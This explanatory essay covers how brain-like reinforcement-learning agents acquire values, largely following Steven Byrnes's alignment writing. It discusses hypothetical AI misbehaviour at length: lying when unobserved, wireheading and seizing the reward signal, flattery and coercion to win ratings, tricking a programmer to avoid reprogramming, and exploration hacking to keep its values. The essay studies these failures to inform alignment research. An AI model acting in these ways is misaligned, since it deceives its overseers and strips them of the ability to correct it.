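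A concept can also correctly identify the cause of a reward without being what the designers wanted the system to value. Suppose the reward in the earlier illustration came from a camera that scored the operator's smile. Credit assignment would then be correct to attach value to "the operator looks pleased", and further rewards would only confirm that concept, since sincere and faked smiles would both be rewarded. The designers would have to change the reward function or find some other way to influence the values.

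If the reward came instead from a careful review of the operator's welfare a month later, valuing the same concept would be a mistake about what caused the reward. So to tell which kind of error an agent has made, one needs to know both which concept it values and how the reward was produced.

The physical source of the reward can become a valued concept too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that agents are more likely to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, including goals related to the feedback mechanism itself. If an operator presses a button to deliver each reward, the button press predicts reward better than the operator's satisfaction does, because operators sometimes press it by mistake. An agent that came to value the button press would have correctly identified the cause of every reward, even if the reward function otherwise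 matched what the designers wanted.

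## How learned values judge plans unlike any seen before

A value function that has correctly predicted every reward so far may still misjudge the agent's next idea. Many value functions can fit the same history of rewards but assign different values to a plan unlike anything in it. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the extreme example of "I like it when reward arrives", a value function that fits every possible history and would attract the agent to wireheading.

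Byrnes's everyday example compares "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". Suppose an AI answers a supervisor's questions and gets a reward of −1 whenever the supervisor thinks it has lied. Two candidate value functions make these predictions:

| What happens | Actual reward | "Lying is bad" | "Getting caught is bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tells the truth and the supervisor believes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
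| The AI lies and the supervisor notices | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The AI lies and nobody notices | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The AI tells the truth and the supervisor thinks it is lying | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The AI could go through thousands of cases like the top two rows without learning which value function is right. Cases like the bottom two would favour the one the designers don't want, "getting caught is bad", which predicts the reward better because the reward depends on what the supervisor notices.

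Designers could try to fix this by asking questions whose answers they secretly know and punishing the AI for lies that seemed safe. Byrnes doubts that such traps, called honeypots, would change what the AI wants. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he imagines a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail without removing his desire to get out. Similarly, an AI caught in a honeypot might conclude only that it had misjudged the risk. Its world-model would improve, but its value function would assign undetected lies the same value as before.

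The rule that credit goes to the active thought supports this, because the AI is probably thinking about having been caught when the punishment arrives. But the thought of lying may get some of the credit. Before anyone punished him, the prisoner also had a strong desire to leave, and an AI need not start out with a comparable desire to lie. The analogy therefore shows only that honeypots can fail.

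If every lie in training was noticed, an AI that begins to lie when unobserved is an example of goal misgeneralization. In new situations, it pursues a goal that fitted its training rewards but is not the intended one. If some lies went unpunished, the reward function itself favoured the wrong goal, and the failure is closer to specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward function in ways its designers did not want.

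Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in 2022 with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin that gave the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. This became much less common when as few as 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, which separated getting the coin from reaching the end. The agent had a critic during training, but it chose its moves with a learned policy and did no planning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how a critic would score plans.

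### How a new idea gets its score

A program that chooses among familiar moves may seldom encounter a case where the candidate value functions disagree. An inventive agent encounters them constantly, because its usefulness comes from having ideas that nobody has tried. Byrnes's examples include inventing something, killing the operator, hacking the reward signal and opening a wormhole to another dimension. He expects the value function to score such thoughts by matching parts of them to older thoughts that the agent was rewarded for.

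Suppose a thought's value is the sum of the values of its concepts, as in the Rescorla-Wagner formula. An AI has learned a value of 2 for finishing a job early, 0.5 for making a backup and −3 for breaking a rule. It then thinks of copying itself to a rented server so that the two copies can share the work. If the thought includes finishing early and making a backup, its value is 2.5. If it also includes breaking a rule, its value is −0.5, and the AI may drop the idea.

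The AI has never received a reward for a plan like this one, and its decision depends on whether it connects the plan with rule-breaking. A neural network would combine the concepts in a more complicated way than a sum, making the score harder for designers to predict.

Scoring a new plan by its resemblance to old ones often works well. Someone who has never visited a cliff will still stay back from its edge because it resembles other dangerous drops. This method fails when the new plan resembles the old ones in most ways but differs in the one that matters.

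### Why search makes the errors worse

An agent that looks for the best plan usually scores many and picks the one with the highest score. This favours plans that the critic happens to overrate. Suppose every plan is really worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The critic is right on average, but its favourite plan is usually an overrated one:

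| Plans considered | Average score of the best-looking plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

Searching through more plans can still lead to a better choice. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 on average and is worth about 2.3. The chosen plan will usually turn out worse than its score, but much better than a plan picked at random.

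Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a flaw that makes the critic score it 50 regardless of its true value. An agent that considers 10 plans has a 1 percent chance of finding one like this, while an agent that considers 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. An agent that finds one will choose it over any sensible plan. Byrnes's argument is mainly about these errors, which are most likely where the critic has had no training.

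Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the overestimation problem in 1993. They were studying Q-learning, a method that estimates a value for each action in each situation and trains these estimates towards:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next situation, s′, and "max" selects the highest of these estimates. The highest estimate is likely to be too high, which inflates the estimate for the previous step. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, from 2010, reduces this bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to score it. In the example where every plan is worth 0, a second critic with independent errors would give the plan the first critic rated highest a score of 0 on average, which is correct.

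The TD formula described earlier has no "max" because it updates values using what the agent actually did. But the agent still chooses the plan with the highest score.

Search can also exploit errors in the world-model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner an "adversarial consumer of its own model", because it searches for actions with high predicted returns and so tends to find the model's optimistic errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalises such exploitation as a "value inversion". This definition depends on whether the model ranks the options correctly, which a model that is accurate on average can still fail to do.

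The critic may also have learned from behaviour unlike the planner's. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes this problem in robot control, where the critic is often trained on a learned actor's behaviour while a separate planner controls the robot. The planner can then take the robot into situations that the critic's training barely covered. Several recent methods reduce this mismatch by keeping the actor's behaviour close to the planner's.

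The problem looks less alarming in measurements than in theory. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners' predicted returns with the returns they received. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. Some overestimation was expected because the value function had been fitted to better-than-average outcomes. The paper finds no evidence that combining sampling with gradient-based search, which repeatedly adjusts a plan in the direction that raises its score, exploits the model more than sampling alone.

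*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns for an agent that had to swing up a two-part pendulum. The paper attributes the small differences to a short planning horizon and to replanning at every step. A planner that controls a pendulum can notice an error almost at once and adjust its next movement, but an agent that has started a year-long project may not find out for months that it overrated the plan.

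### A frozen classifier for joy and praise

LeCun's position paper does not explain how to compute its proposed rewards for praise and for joy in nearby people. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes works out how the frozen video classifier mentioned earlier might compute them. Engineers would record video from a robot's cameras and microphones while it did more or less random things. They would then pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions:

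- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising it?
- Is a human in pain?

The first four ratings would count in the robot's favour and the last against it. The engineers would train a neural network to predict the combined score for any frame, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost module. The critic would learn from experience to forecast the frozen network's scores.

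Suppose the AI thinks of strapping people to beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking the AI. This plan could get the highest scores for company, interaction, joy and praise, and no penalty for pain. Byrnes adds that the AI would not necessarily want to do it.

The classifier, which is part of the intrinsic cost, has to generalize from the labelled frames to scenes the labellers never saw. If it classifies delirium as happiness, that is a failure of outer alignment. The critic has to generalize from past scores to plans the AI has not tried, and it is a failure of inner alignment if the critic predicts a good score for a plan that the classifier would score badly. The questions put to the labellers could also be at fault, since labellers might honestly rate the drugged people as joyful and the classifier would then be reproducing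 their answers correctly.

The two modules' errors can combine. If the critic's forecast decides whether the AI carries out the drug plan, there are four possibilities:

| | Critic forecasts the score correctly | Critic gets the score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier would score the scene badly | The AI rejects the plan | The AI carries out the plan, then the bad score corrects the critic |
| Classifier would score the scene well | The AI carries out the plan, and the good score confirms the critic | The AI rejects the plan |

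In the bottom right cell, the critic's error cancels out the classifier's, so people are safe for now. A more accurate critic would make the AI more dangerous in this case, and would help only if the classifier scored the scene correctly. Because the classifier is frozen, more experience would never correct its mistakes.

The more options an AI searches through, the more likely it is to find one that the classifier or the critic scores too highly. In Byrnes's example of a classifier failure, the AI likes watching films of happy people because the classifier gives them a good score, even though no one is actually present. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures score even better. Similarly, comparing a wide range of unusual plans can lead the AI to choose one that the critic overrates. A person might say that the plan exploits a flaw in the critic, but to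 the AI it would seem a brilliant solution.

Byrnes thinks the classifier might generalize better if it worked from the AI's internal representation of a scene rather than from raw video, but labelling could become much harder. For example, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which one the AI is thinking about. The labellers would then have to work that out from the AI's internal activity.

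In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes says generalization can happen "upstream" or "downstream" of the reward signal. The classifier is upstream because its output helps determine the reward, and the value function is downstream because it learns from the reward. He argues that brains need both. Hardwired circuits can detect a big spider in view, but not one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the value function generalized, someone who closed their eyes would stop receiving negative reward and eventually learn that hidden spiders are fine. A learned predictor upstream can keep producing negative reward at the thought of the spider, so the fear lasts. Freezing a good classifier could make an AI's concern for people last in the same way, but the AI's search for plans could exploit any mistakes in the classifier.

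### Pessimism and several critics

Designers can make an agent pessimistic about plans that its critic knows little about. A common way is to train several critics and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty:

score = average estimate − k × disagreement

The designers choose k, and a larger k makes the agent more cautious. TD3, an algorithm that Scott Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to compute training targets. In the example with 1,000 worthless plans, scoring each plan by the lower of two independent estimates would reduce the average overrating of the best-looking plan from 3.2 to about 2.0, and using the lowest of five would reduce it to about 0.75. *Dream-MPC* recommends ensembles of world-models to reduce exploitation.

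This works only if the critics make different mistakes. Critics trained on the same rewards may all learn to score getting caught as bad. They will then all score a lie nobody can detect as fine, and the penalty for disagreement will be zero. If some of them instead learn to score lying itself as bad, the disagreement could prompt the agent to ask a human before going ahead.

Pessimism also discourages good plans. Suppose a routine plan has an estimated value of 5 and no uncertainty, while two new plans each have an estimate of 20 and an uncertainty of 10. One new plan would be a breakthrough, and the other would be a disaster. Both score 10 with k = 1, which beats the routine plan, and 0 with k = 2, which loses to it. Since the new plans get the same score for any k, no choice of k will let the agent accept the breakthrough and reject the disaster.

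Byrnes makes the same objection to penalising an AI for straying from familiar situations. He sees the idea as the start of a promising research direction, but thinks the obvious versions would cripple the AI's ability to make new connections and do research. *SAFER* (2026) describes a similar dilemma in planning for self-driving cars, where staying within the model's training data means giving up any improvement beyond it. It proposes staging likely failures offline, having an expert annotate them, and repeatedly refitting the model on the situations that the planner actually reaches. This is much harder to do for an AI that invents new technology, because engineers would have to stage the consequences of something that doesn't exist yet, rather than a known hazard such as a dangerous junction.

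### Is the intended goal simpler?

If several goals fit the rewards, the learning algorithm's biases influence which one it learns. Many algorithms favour simple solutions, so designers might hope that the intended goal is the simplest. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth explores this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

Wentworth's proposal begins with a network that learns to predict the world without any reward. He expects it to form "natural abstractions", concepts that summarise the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The concept "tree", for example, leaves out the position of every molecule, and many kinds of neural network develop a simple internal representation of it. Wentworth gives about a 70 percent chance that networks trained for prediction will also form a simple internal representation of human values. Later training on imperfect data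 about what people want could then build on this existing concept.

Byrnes illustrates the idea by imagining someone who doesn't speak your language pointing to two power outlets. You will assume they mean power outlets, although "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver" fits just as well.

The best prediction of the training data comes from a model of how people produced it, including their mistakes. Wentworth therefore needs data good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the network to work out in detail how people produced it. He says such data may not exist. Even if the network does represent human values simply, he gives the next step only a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, and he gives the whole path about 10 percent.

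In the lying example, suppose "lying is bad" is 10 bits simpler than "getting caught is bad", so a learner that prefers simpler hypotheses initially considers it about 1,000 times as likely. The true reward depends on getting caught, but random errors sometimes swap rewards of 0 and −1. If this happens 10 percent of the time, about four unnoticed lies are enough, on average, to cancel the initial advantage. If it happens 40 percent of the time, it takes about 85. Noise can therefore protect the simpler goal for a while, but it also makes it harder to learn that lying is bad in the first place.

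Byrnes doubts that there is such a head start. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he points out that "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He thinks the AI would learn the latter first, because people visibly get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. If so, stopping the training early or applying the usual penalties for complexity would not help, since the AI would have been learning the wrong goal from the start. Early concepts also tend to block later ones, which would make this worse.

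He also argues that simplicity is at most a tie-breaker. A value function can learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue, so a more capable one could learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will notice. Once the AI has broken some rules and benefited, its rewards favour the rule with the exception.

This argument is strong if supervisors miss some violations, as they almost certainly will. It is weaker for an AI that has not yet got away with a violation, because the AI's learning biases then matter more. For that case, Byrnes offers a plausible guess about which concept the AI learns first, but does not measure which is simpler.

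In comments on *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth says many readers misunderstood the claim. He is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values themselves are. Byrnes comments that an AI could easily learn what people mean by "human values", but that this meaning is full of contradictions. Someone who maximised "human values" as YouTube videos use the phrase might produce many displays of virtue but little improvement in the world.

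In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes accepts that some goals designers might want, such as helping people act on their own wishes and not manipulating them, are simple in everyday human terms. But he argues that these ideas depend on a mistaken intuition that a person's free choices have no earlier causes. An AI might learn such a goal early because it is simple, then find it harder to apply as it comes to understand why people want what they want.

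## Whether learned values should keep being corrected by reward

If reward keeps correcting the value function for as long as the agent runs, an agent that carries out a plan it overrated can lower its estimate for next time. But the reward function contains mistakes too, and a value function that keeps learning from it will eventually fit them.

### Outer and inner alignment

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment, either of which can fail. A reward function is outer-aligned if it outputs more when the agent is doing what the designer intended and less when it isn't. An agent is inner-aligned if the value its learned value function gives a plan matches the reward the plan would actually bring.

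An agent with both kinds of alignment would try to do what its designer intended. Byrnes leaves open what that is because he thinks people have not yet settled what an AGI should want. The designer might want an AI that shares humanity's values, or one that only wants to invent a better solar cell.

Both terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which used them for cases where an automated search, like evolution, produces the whole agent. Inner alignment there concerns the goals of the algorithm the search finds, whereas in Byrnes's usage it concerns one trained part of an agent that people designed. He thinks the two uses have much in common but warns readers not to confuse them.

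### When a better prediction makes a worse agent

Fully achieving both inner and outer alignment would lead the agent to hack its reward system. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would give an enormous score to a plan to break in and turn the reward signal up to its maximum, because that plan really would bring enormous reward. The agent would then carry it out. If the value function gives the plan a low score, its prediction is wrong, and the agent is inner-misaligned by definition.

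Some invented numbers make the conflict easier to see:

| Plan | Value now | Reward it would bring | Value the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the operator | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Secretly seizing the reward signal | −5 | 1,000 | −100 |

Raising the value of helping from 4 to 5 and raising the value of seizing the reward signal from −5 to 1,000 both make the predictions more accurate. The first change also brings the agent closer to what the designer wants, but the second turns a helpful AI into one that will wirehead.

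Byrnes proposes calling an update good if it moves the value function's estimates towards the designer's intention, and bad if it moves them away. He accepts that the update in favour of wireheading improves inner alignment, but still counts it as a bad update that designers need to prevent.

A reward function can punish hacking only while it controls the reward signal. After a successful hack, the code that the designers wrote no longer determines the reward. This is a problem for the objection that the reward function is at fault because a properly outer-aligned one would punish hacking.

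The harder problem is applying Byrnes's standard. The agent's values change all the time, and a program that could check every change against the designer's intention would be close to the reward function that nobody knows how to write. Designers need a cruder rule for when to let reward change the agent's values.

### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes looks for such a rule in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He distinguishes two kinds of learning. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and loving it gives them a new desire. In a brain-like agent, reward drives the second kind, which Byrnes describes as "sculpting" the agent's desires to match the reward function more and more closely.

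With over-sculpting, the learned values come to match the reward too closely. If the reward depends partly on feedback from people, an AI may begin by wanting to do good work, then discover that flattery earns the same feedback with less effort. In Byrnes's extreme case, it eventually kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good ratings.

This kind of specification gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone tries hard to increase it. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet shoe factory that got a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes.

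The obvious remedy is to stop reward from changing the agent's desires by setting their learning rate to zero. The agent would still have to keep learning about the world, but it would plan with the values it already has. Byrnes doesn't expect this to reduce the agent's ability much, since planning can work without new desires. Habits may need new desires, but designers could probably keep these too weak to override the ones that matter for safety.

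Halting the updates leads to under-sculpting, in which the agent keeps whatever misconceptions it had when the learning stopped. Byrnes uses this idea to redescribe goal misgeneralization as desires going wrong because nobody updated them, and specification gaming as updates making desires worse.

An agent can have both problems at once. For example, it might have learned to flatter its supervisor while still having a childish idea of what makes people happy. So there may be no right amount of sculpting in between, although the two names suggest there is.

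### Why early stopping doesn't work

Engineers already stop training early to avoid overfitting. A model trained on noisy data tends to learn the simple, real pattern first and memorise the noise later, so stopping at the right moment leaves it with the pattern but not the noise.

Stopping reward corrections early would work on an agent's desires only if the designer's intention were the simple pattern that the agent learns first. Byrnes expects the opposite, for example that an AI would learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to avoid lying. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) adds the example of an AI that wants the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh expressed approval every time he approved of something, but the AI may not have been honest each of those times. If "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than "being honest", there is no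 good moment to stop correcting the AI's desires with reward.

More examples also don't correct the flaws in a reward function the way they tend to average out random errors. If supervisors never notice a certain kind of lie, they will miss it in a million more examples too.

Chatbots that learn from human feedback usually have another safeguard, a penalty for straying too far from behaviour that people have approved. Byrnes considers this a separate matter, because it restricts what a system does rather than what it wants. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been, so the desire is in his brain but has barely affected his behaviour. An agent could likewise behave normally for years with a desire that would affect its actions only when an opportunity came up.

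Byrnes is more hopeful about preventing some updates and allowing others. For instance, if designers had given an agent one important desire by hand, they could let its other desires keep changing but cap their strength so that none could compete with it. The agent would still have the other problems of under-sculpting.

### Values that depend on the order of experience

If reward kept correcting the agent's learned values forever, designers could study the reward function to work out which strategies would score well, though they would miss strategies that depend on technology nobody has invented. If the correction stopped, they would also need to know what the agent had experienced by then, and in what order.

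As an illustration, imagine two copies of an AI that each try asking a human for help four times. They start with a value of 0 for asking, and every reward moves the value halfway towards itself:

| | Rewards, in order | Value after four tries |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| Copy B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

Both copies have received the same rewards, but if the designers stop the updates here, copy B will always be much more inclined to ask than the other copy. If both copies keep learning and get the same six rewards next, the gap between them shrinks from 0.56 to less than 0.01. However, further learning does not remove every effect of order, as Kamin's blocking experiments showed.

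Byrnes calls this path-dependence the minor peril of under-sculpting because designers can still make some guesses about the result. He worries more that the concepts themselves will change.

### When the agent's concepts change

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards its goal.

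In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world and its goal are both defined in terms of everyday objects. Then a prankster upgrades the model to one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, which the new model doesn't provide, so the function produces an error and the robot crashes.

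A brain-like agent would probably keep acting rather than crash, because a neural network outputs a score for any input. But the score might no longer mean what the designers thought it did.

Byrnes gives the example of an AI with the goal "Do what I, the human, want you to do". At first the AI thinks of the human as a single rational agent, so the goal seems clear. Later it learns that this person has contradictory wishes, which vary with the situation and come from a brain made of neurons. The AI may still have the same goal, but it is no longer obvious what the goal refers to.

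The usual human example is a religious person who wants to get into heaven and then loses their faith. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* describes this person as having to rebuild their preferences to fit a new view of the world. Wei Dai doubts that this case is severe, because a world of people and inanimate matter is much like the believer's old world without the gods. Working out which movements of particles count as pain would be much harder.

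According to Wei Dai, people mostly avoid that harder crisis by keeping their everyday concepts and using physics only when it is useful. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers whether a brain-like agent might do the same. When he walks at night, the moon seems to follow him, so his intuitive picture must put it at the wrong distance. He could still work at NASA planning trips to the moon, because he would use different concepts there.

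An AI that is supposed to dislike manipulating people might do it anyway, because its dislike would be attached to the everyday idea of manipulation, which includes a mistaken view of free choice. When the AI planned a conversation, it would use its more accurate model of what influences people, where that idea has no clear place. Byrnes thinks people who are good at influencing others already do something like this, and tend to think of what they do as counsel or inspiration.

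One commenter on that post argues that there must be a better notion of manipulation for an AI to find. On this view, a general intelligence solves problems by giving subproblems to different parts of itself, and it would never get anything done if those parts hijacked one another. Any capable AI therefore has to discover some form of non-manipulation. Byrnes replies that human thought doesn't have such separate parts, since someone working out how to dry a sweater before going out still has the larger aim of looking nice in the back of their mind. The commenter objects that people often lose sight of the larger aim. Even if the commenter's argument is right, it shows only that an AI would avoid manipulating itself. The AI would still need a reason to avoid manipulating people.

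Ontological crises also come without warning. Byrnes imagines an AI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, so people have given it more and more autonomy. Then it reads a philosophy book and comes to believe in panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. Once it has adapted its values to this belief, it may no longer value human lives above rocks. Tests before deployment could easily miss this, because the AI would not yet have had the idea.

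### Why "human flourishing" seems safer than it is

A concept can also cause trouble even if the AI's world-view doesn't change. Byrnes describes concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations that usually occur together but can occur separately in unusual cases. Suppose an AI that wants people to flourish considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. That might make the person happier, but it would also take away something central to their life.

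A person faced with this choice would think about it from several angles and notice how they felt each time, which in Byrnes's account means repeatedly consulting their innate social instincts. Byrnes can only guess what an AI without such instincts would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with several clearer ones. New concepts start with no value, so if the designers had halted the updates, the AI could end up indifferent to all of them.

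Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because of an illusion. In *Valence & Normativity*, he points out that the moon seems good to someone because their brain has learned to raise the valence of thoughts that include it, not because the goodness is in the moon itself. Phrases such as "human flourishing" work similarly, but approval is part of their meaning. When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they mostly check whether it seems good to them, so the concept always appears to extend correctly to new cases. An AI that has learned the phrase has only the associations, with no link to the human reactions that people use to extend it.

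Readers might object that chatbots already give sensible answers about whether some science-fiction scenario counts as human flourishing. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and reactions to it, so these scenarios are not really new to the chatbot. A truly new scenario would be more like today's world as seen by an ancient Egyptian.

Another reader, commenting on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, argues that people get much of their morality from culture and explicit reasoning rather than instinct. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without being troubled by their suffering. Utilitarian concern for all strangers is a recent idea, and some people now feel it strongly because they have thought about it so much. An AI might similarly consult moral intuitions it had learned from human writing.

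This is a serious objection to the claim that only innate instincts can extend moral concepts. But in the reader's own account, moral reasoning changes what people feel, so their values keep updating as they think. Freezing an AI's values would prevent this updating. The history of slavery also shows that instincts alone don't reliably make people feel compassion for the person in front of them.

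Byrnes doesn't rule out avoiding fuzzy concepts altogether by giving the AI a goal so precise that no later discovery could blur it. But he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future an AI could create, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue above all else, and help protect the world from other AIs.

### Would the failure be blatant or mild?

People who worry about over-sculpting mostly expect an extreme failure. For example, an AI that maximised happiness might wipe out humanity and fill the galaxy with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

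They disagree much more about under-sculpting. Some expect scheming and human extinction here too. Others expect the AI to go wrong gradually, to make philosophical mistakes, or to bring about a good future that falls far short of what was possible. Byrnes points to an exchange about whether AIs might be slightly "nice" to people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected egregious failures, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected something less blatant.

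Byrnes says the answer depends a lot on the specific proposal, but he tends to expect a blatant failure. This is partly because of the illusion about words like "flourishing", and partly because he thinks most common-sense ideas of what is good rest on confused concepts that will stop making sense once an AI understands the world better. He admits that this is more of "a vibe" than an argument. He also warns that philosophical mistakes can be serious, and gives "slavery is fine" as an example.

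How hard the AI searches for plans probably also matters. If its concept of flourishing is slightly wrong, an AI that considers only a few ordinary plans will more often make small mistakes that people can notice.

### Reactions that confirm themselves

A learned reaction sometimes stops updating without anyone deciding it should. In Byrnes's model, this happens when the hardwired circuits simply follow a predictor's output, as they did while David Burns stood terrified on the ladder.

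The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote about such cases in 2021 under the name "trapped priors". Someone can meet thousands of harmless garden spiders and remain terrified of them, because nothing in the brain supplies the ground truth that the fear is unwarranted. The fear is also unpleasant in itself, so every encounter brings negative reward. The value function may therefore be learning correctly from that reward and still rate spiders as terrible.

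In 2025, Byrnes thought that a similar pause in learning helped to explain human kindness. People learn compassion mainly from others who are physically present, but they do not unlearn it when those others are out of sight. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he had drawn too strong a connection. He now thinks compassion depends mostly on the reward being tied to the right thing, in this case a belief about how someone else is feeling. Pausing the updates by itself leads only to things like phobias and risk aversion. A ruthless AI with a permanent fear of getting caught would still be ruthless, and would wait until it had a very good plan.

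### When the agent protects its own values

An agent may also deliberately keep its values from changing by avoiding situations whose rewards would change them. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar.

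An AI would have more direct methods, because editing code is much easier than brain surgery. It could change its learning rates, build a successor with different update rules, or give itself a way to inspect and undo each change to its desires. Even without access to its code, it might influence which concepts get credit for a reward by choosing what to think about.

If an agent avoids situations where reward would change its values, whether this helps the designers depends on what it values at the time. An AI that cared about honesty might turn down work in which lying was rewarded, and so protect a value the designers wanted. But if it cared only about not getting caught, it might avoid tests that could have corrected it.

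Byrnes expects most capable agents to protect their values by default, without needing a special drive to do so. He imagines an AI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to reprogram it. It considers letting her, but rejects the idea because it would then stop working on cancer and a cure would become less likely. Then it thinks of tricking her, and that thought gets a high score. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal about the distant future, which makes protecting one's values an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps. People reason this way too, and someone in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that would make them blissfully content with the world as it is.

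This default is strong, but Byrnes warns against treating it as inevitable. An agent can have other desires besides its long-term goals, and some of these may lead it to accept changes or even seek them out. People often look back on how their desires have changed over the decades and feel that they have become wiser. They may partly be making the best of something they could not have prevented. This weakens the human example as evidence about AI, since an AI could have much more control over how it changes.

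An agent can also have desires about its desires. It might want to obey the law without wanting to have that desire, and would then have some reason to change itself. Byrnes expects this to be uncommon by default, because an agent that wants to obey the law can see that keeping this desire will help it obey. He thinks such conflicts in people almost always involve pride or shame about how others see them.

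The best outcome would be a corrigible agent, one that wants people to remain able to correct it and switch it off. But a brain-like agent starts with random values, so it can't be corrigible from the beginning. Early in training, its designers rely on it being too incompetent to interfere with its own learning, and later they rely on it not wanting to. Byrnes calls the transition between the two terrifying, because the agent has to acquire the right motives before it becomes able to stop people from correcting it.

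### The two dilemmas of 2026

In July 2026, Byrnes restated these problems as two dilemmas. The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" is about an AI's immediate sense that something is good or bad, which it learns from a system that labels examples. The "value drift dilemma" is about particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad.

| | If they can keep changing | If they stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
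| Learned reactions | New technology leads to cases where the labels no longer match what the designers intended | The AI's understanding changes, so its old reactions no longer mean what they used to |
| Particular values | Nobody can work out what the AI will want in a very different future | The AI can't grow morally, and its values may break down in a very different future |

Byrnes describes repeatedly ruling out one approach because the AI's values could drift, then ruling out another because its values were frozen. This began to look like a proof that alignment was impossible. He eventually decided that both problems are unavoidable, since they would apply to humanity's future even if nobody could ever build an AGI.

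If he has to choose, Byrnes now leans towards letting the reactions keep updating and leaving the values free to change, mainly because people already work this way. He also thinks an AI could use foresight to preserve the values that matter most to it. Human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very capable AI could notice that its standards were slipping and decide to stop the decline. Designers might also postpone some of the trouble by having the AI think through new technologies with people before anyone builds them, but not all of it, because philosophical reflection alone can drastically change an agent's concepts.

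The comparison with people is only partly reassuring. People constantly correct one another, and Byrnes raises the worry that they start to think or behave badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. He answers with the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and Lee was far less powerful than the AI Byrnes has in mind.

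The appeal to foresight also assumes that the AI already has good values by the time it can protect them. If it has only learned to avoid getting caught, it will use the same foresight to stop anyone from correcting that.

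## Proposals for giving such an agent the intended values

An AI can use foresight to protect good values only if it already has some. Designers could try to edit these values directly into the learned value function, or look for a reward function that would lead it to learn them.

### Writing a value in by hand

Byrnes suggested the direct approach in 2023 as a plan for what he called "mediocre alignment". In his example, the person you admire most tells you that the moon is the most wonderful thing there is, and you are young enough to be completely won over. From then on, moon posters and trading cards have some appeal, and a villain's plan to blow up the moon seems terrible. Changing the value of one concept has changed how you feel about many plans.

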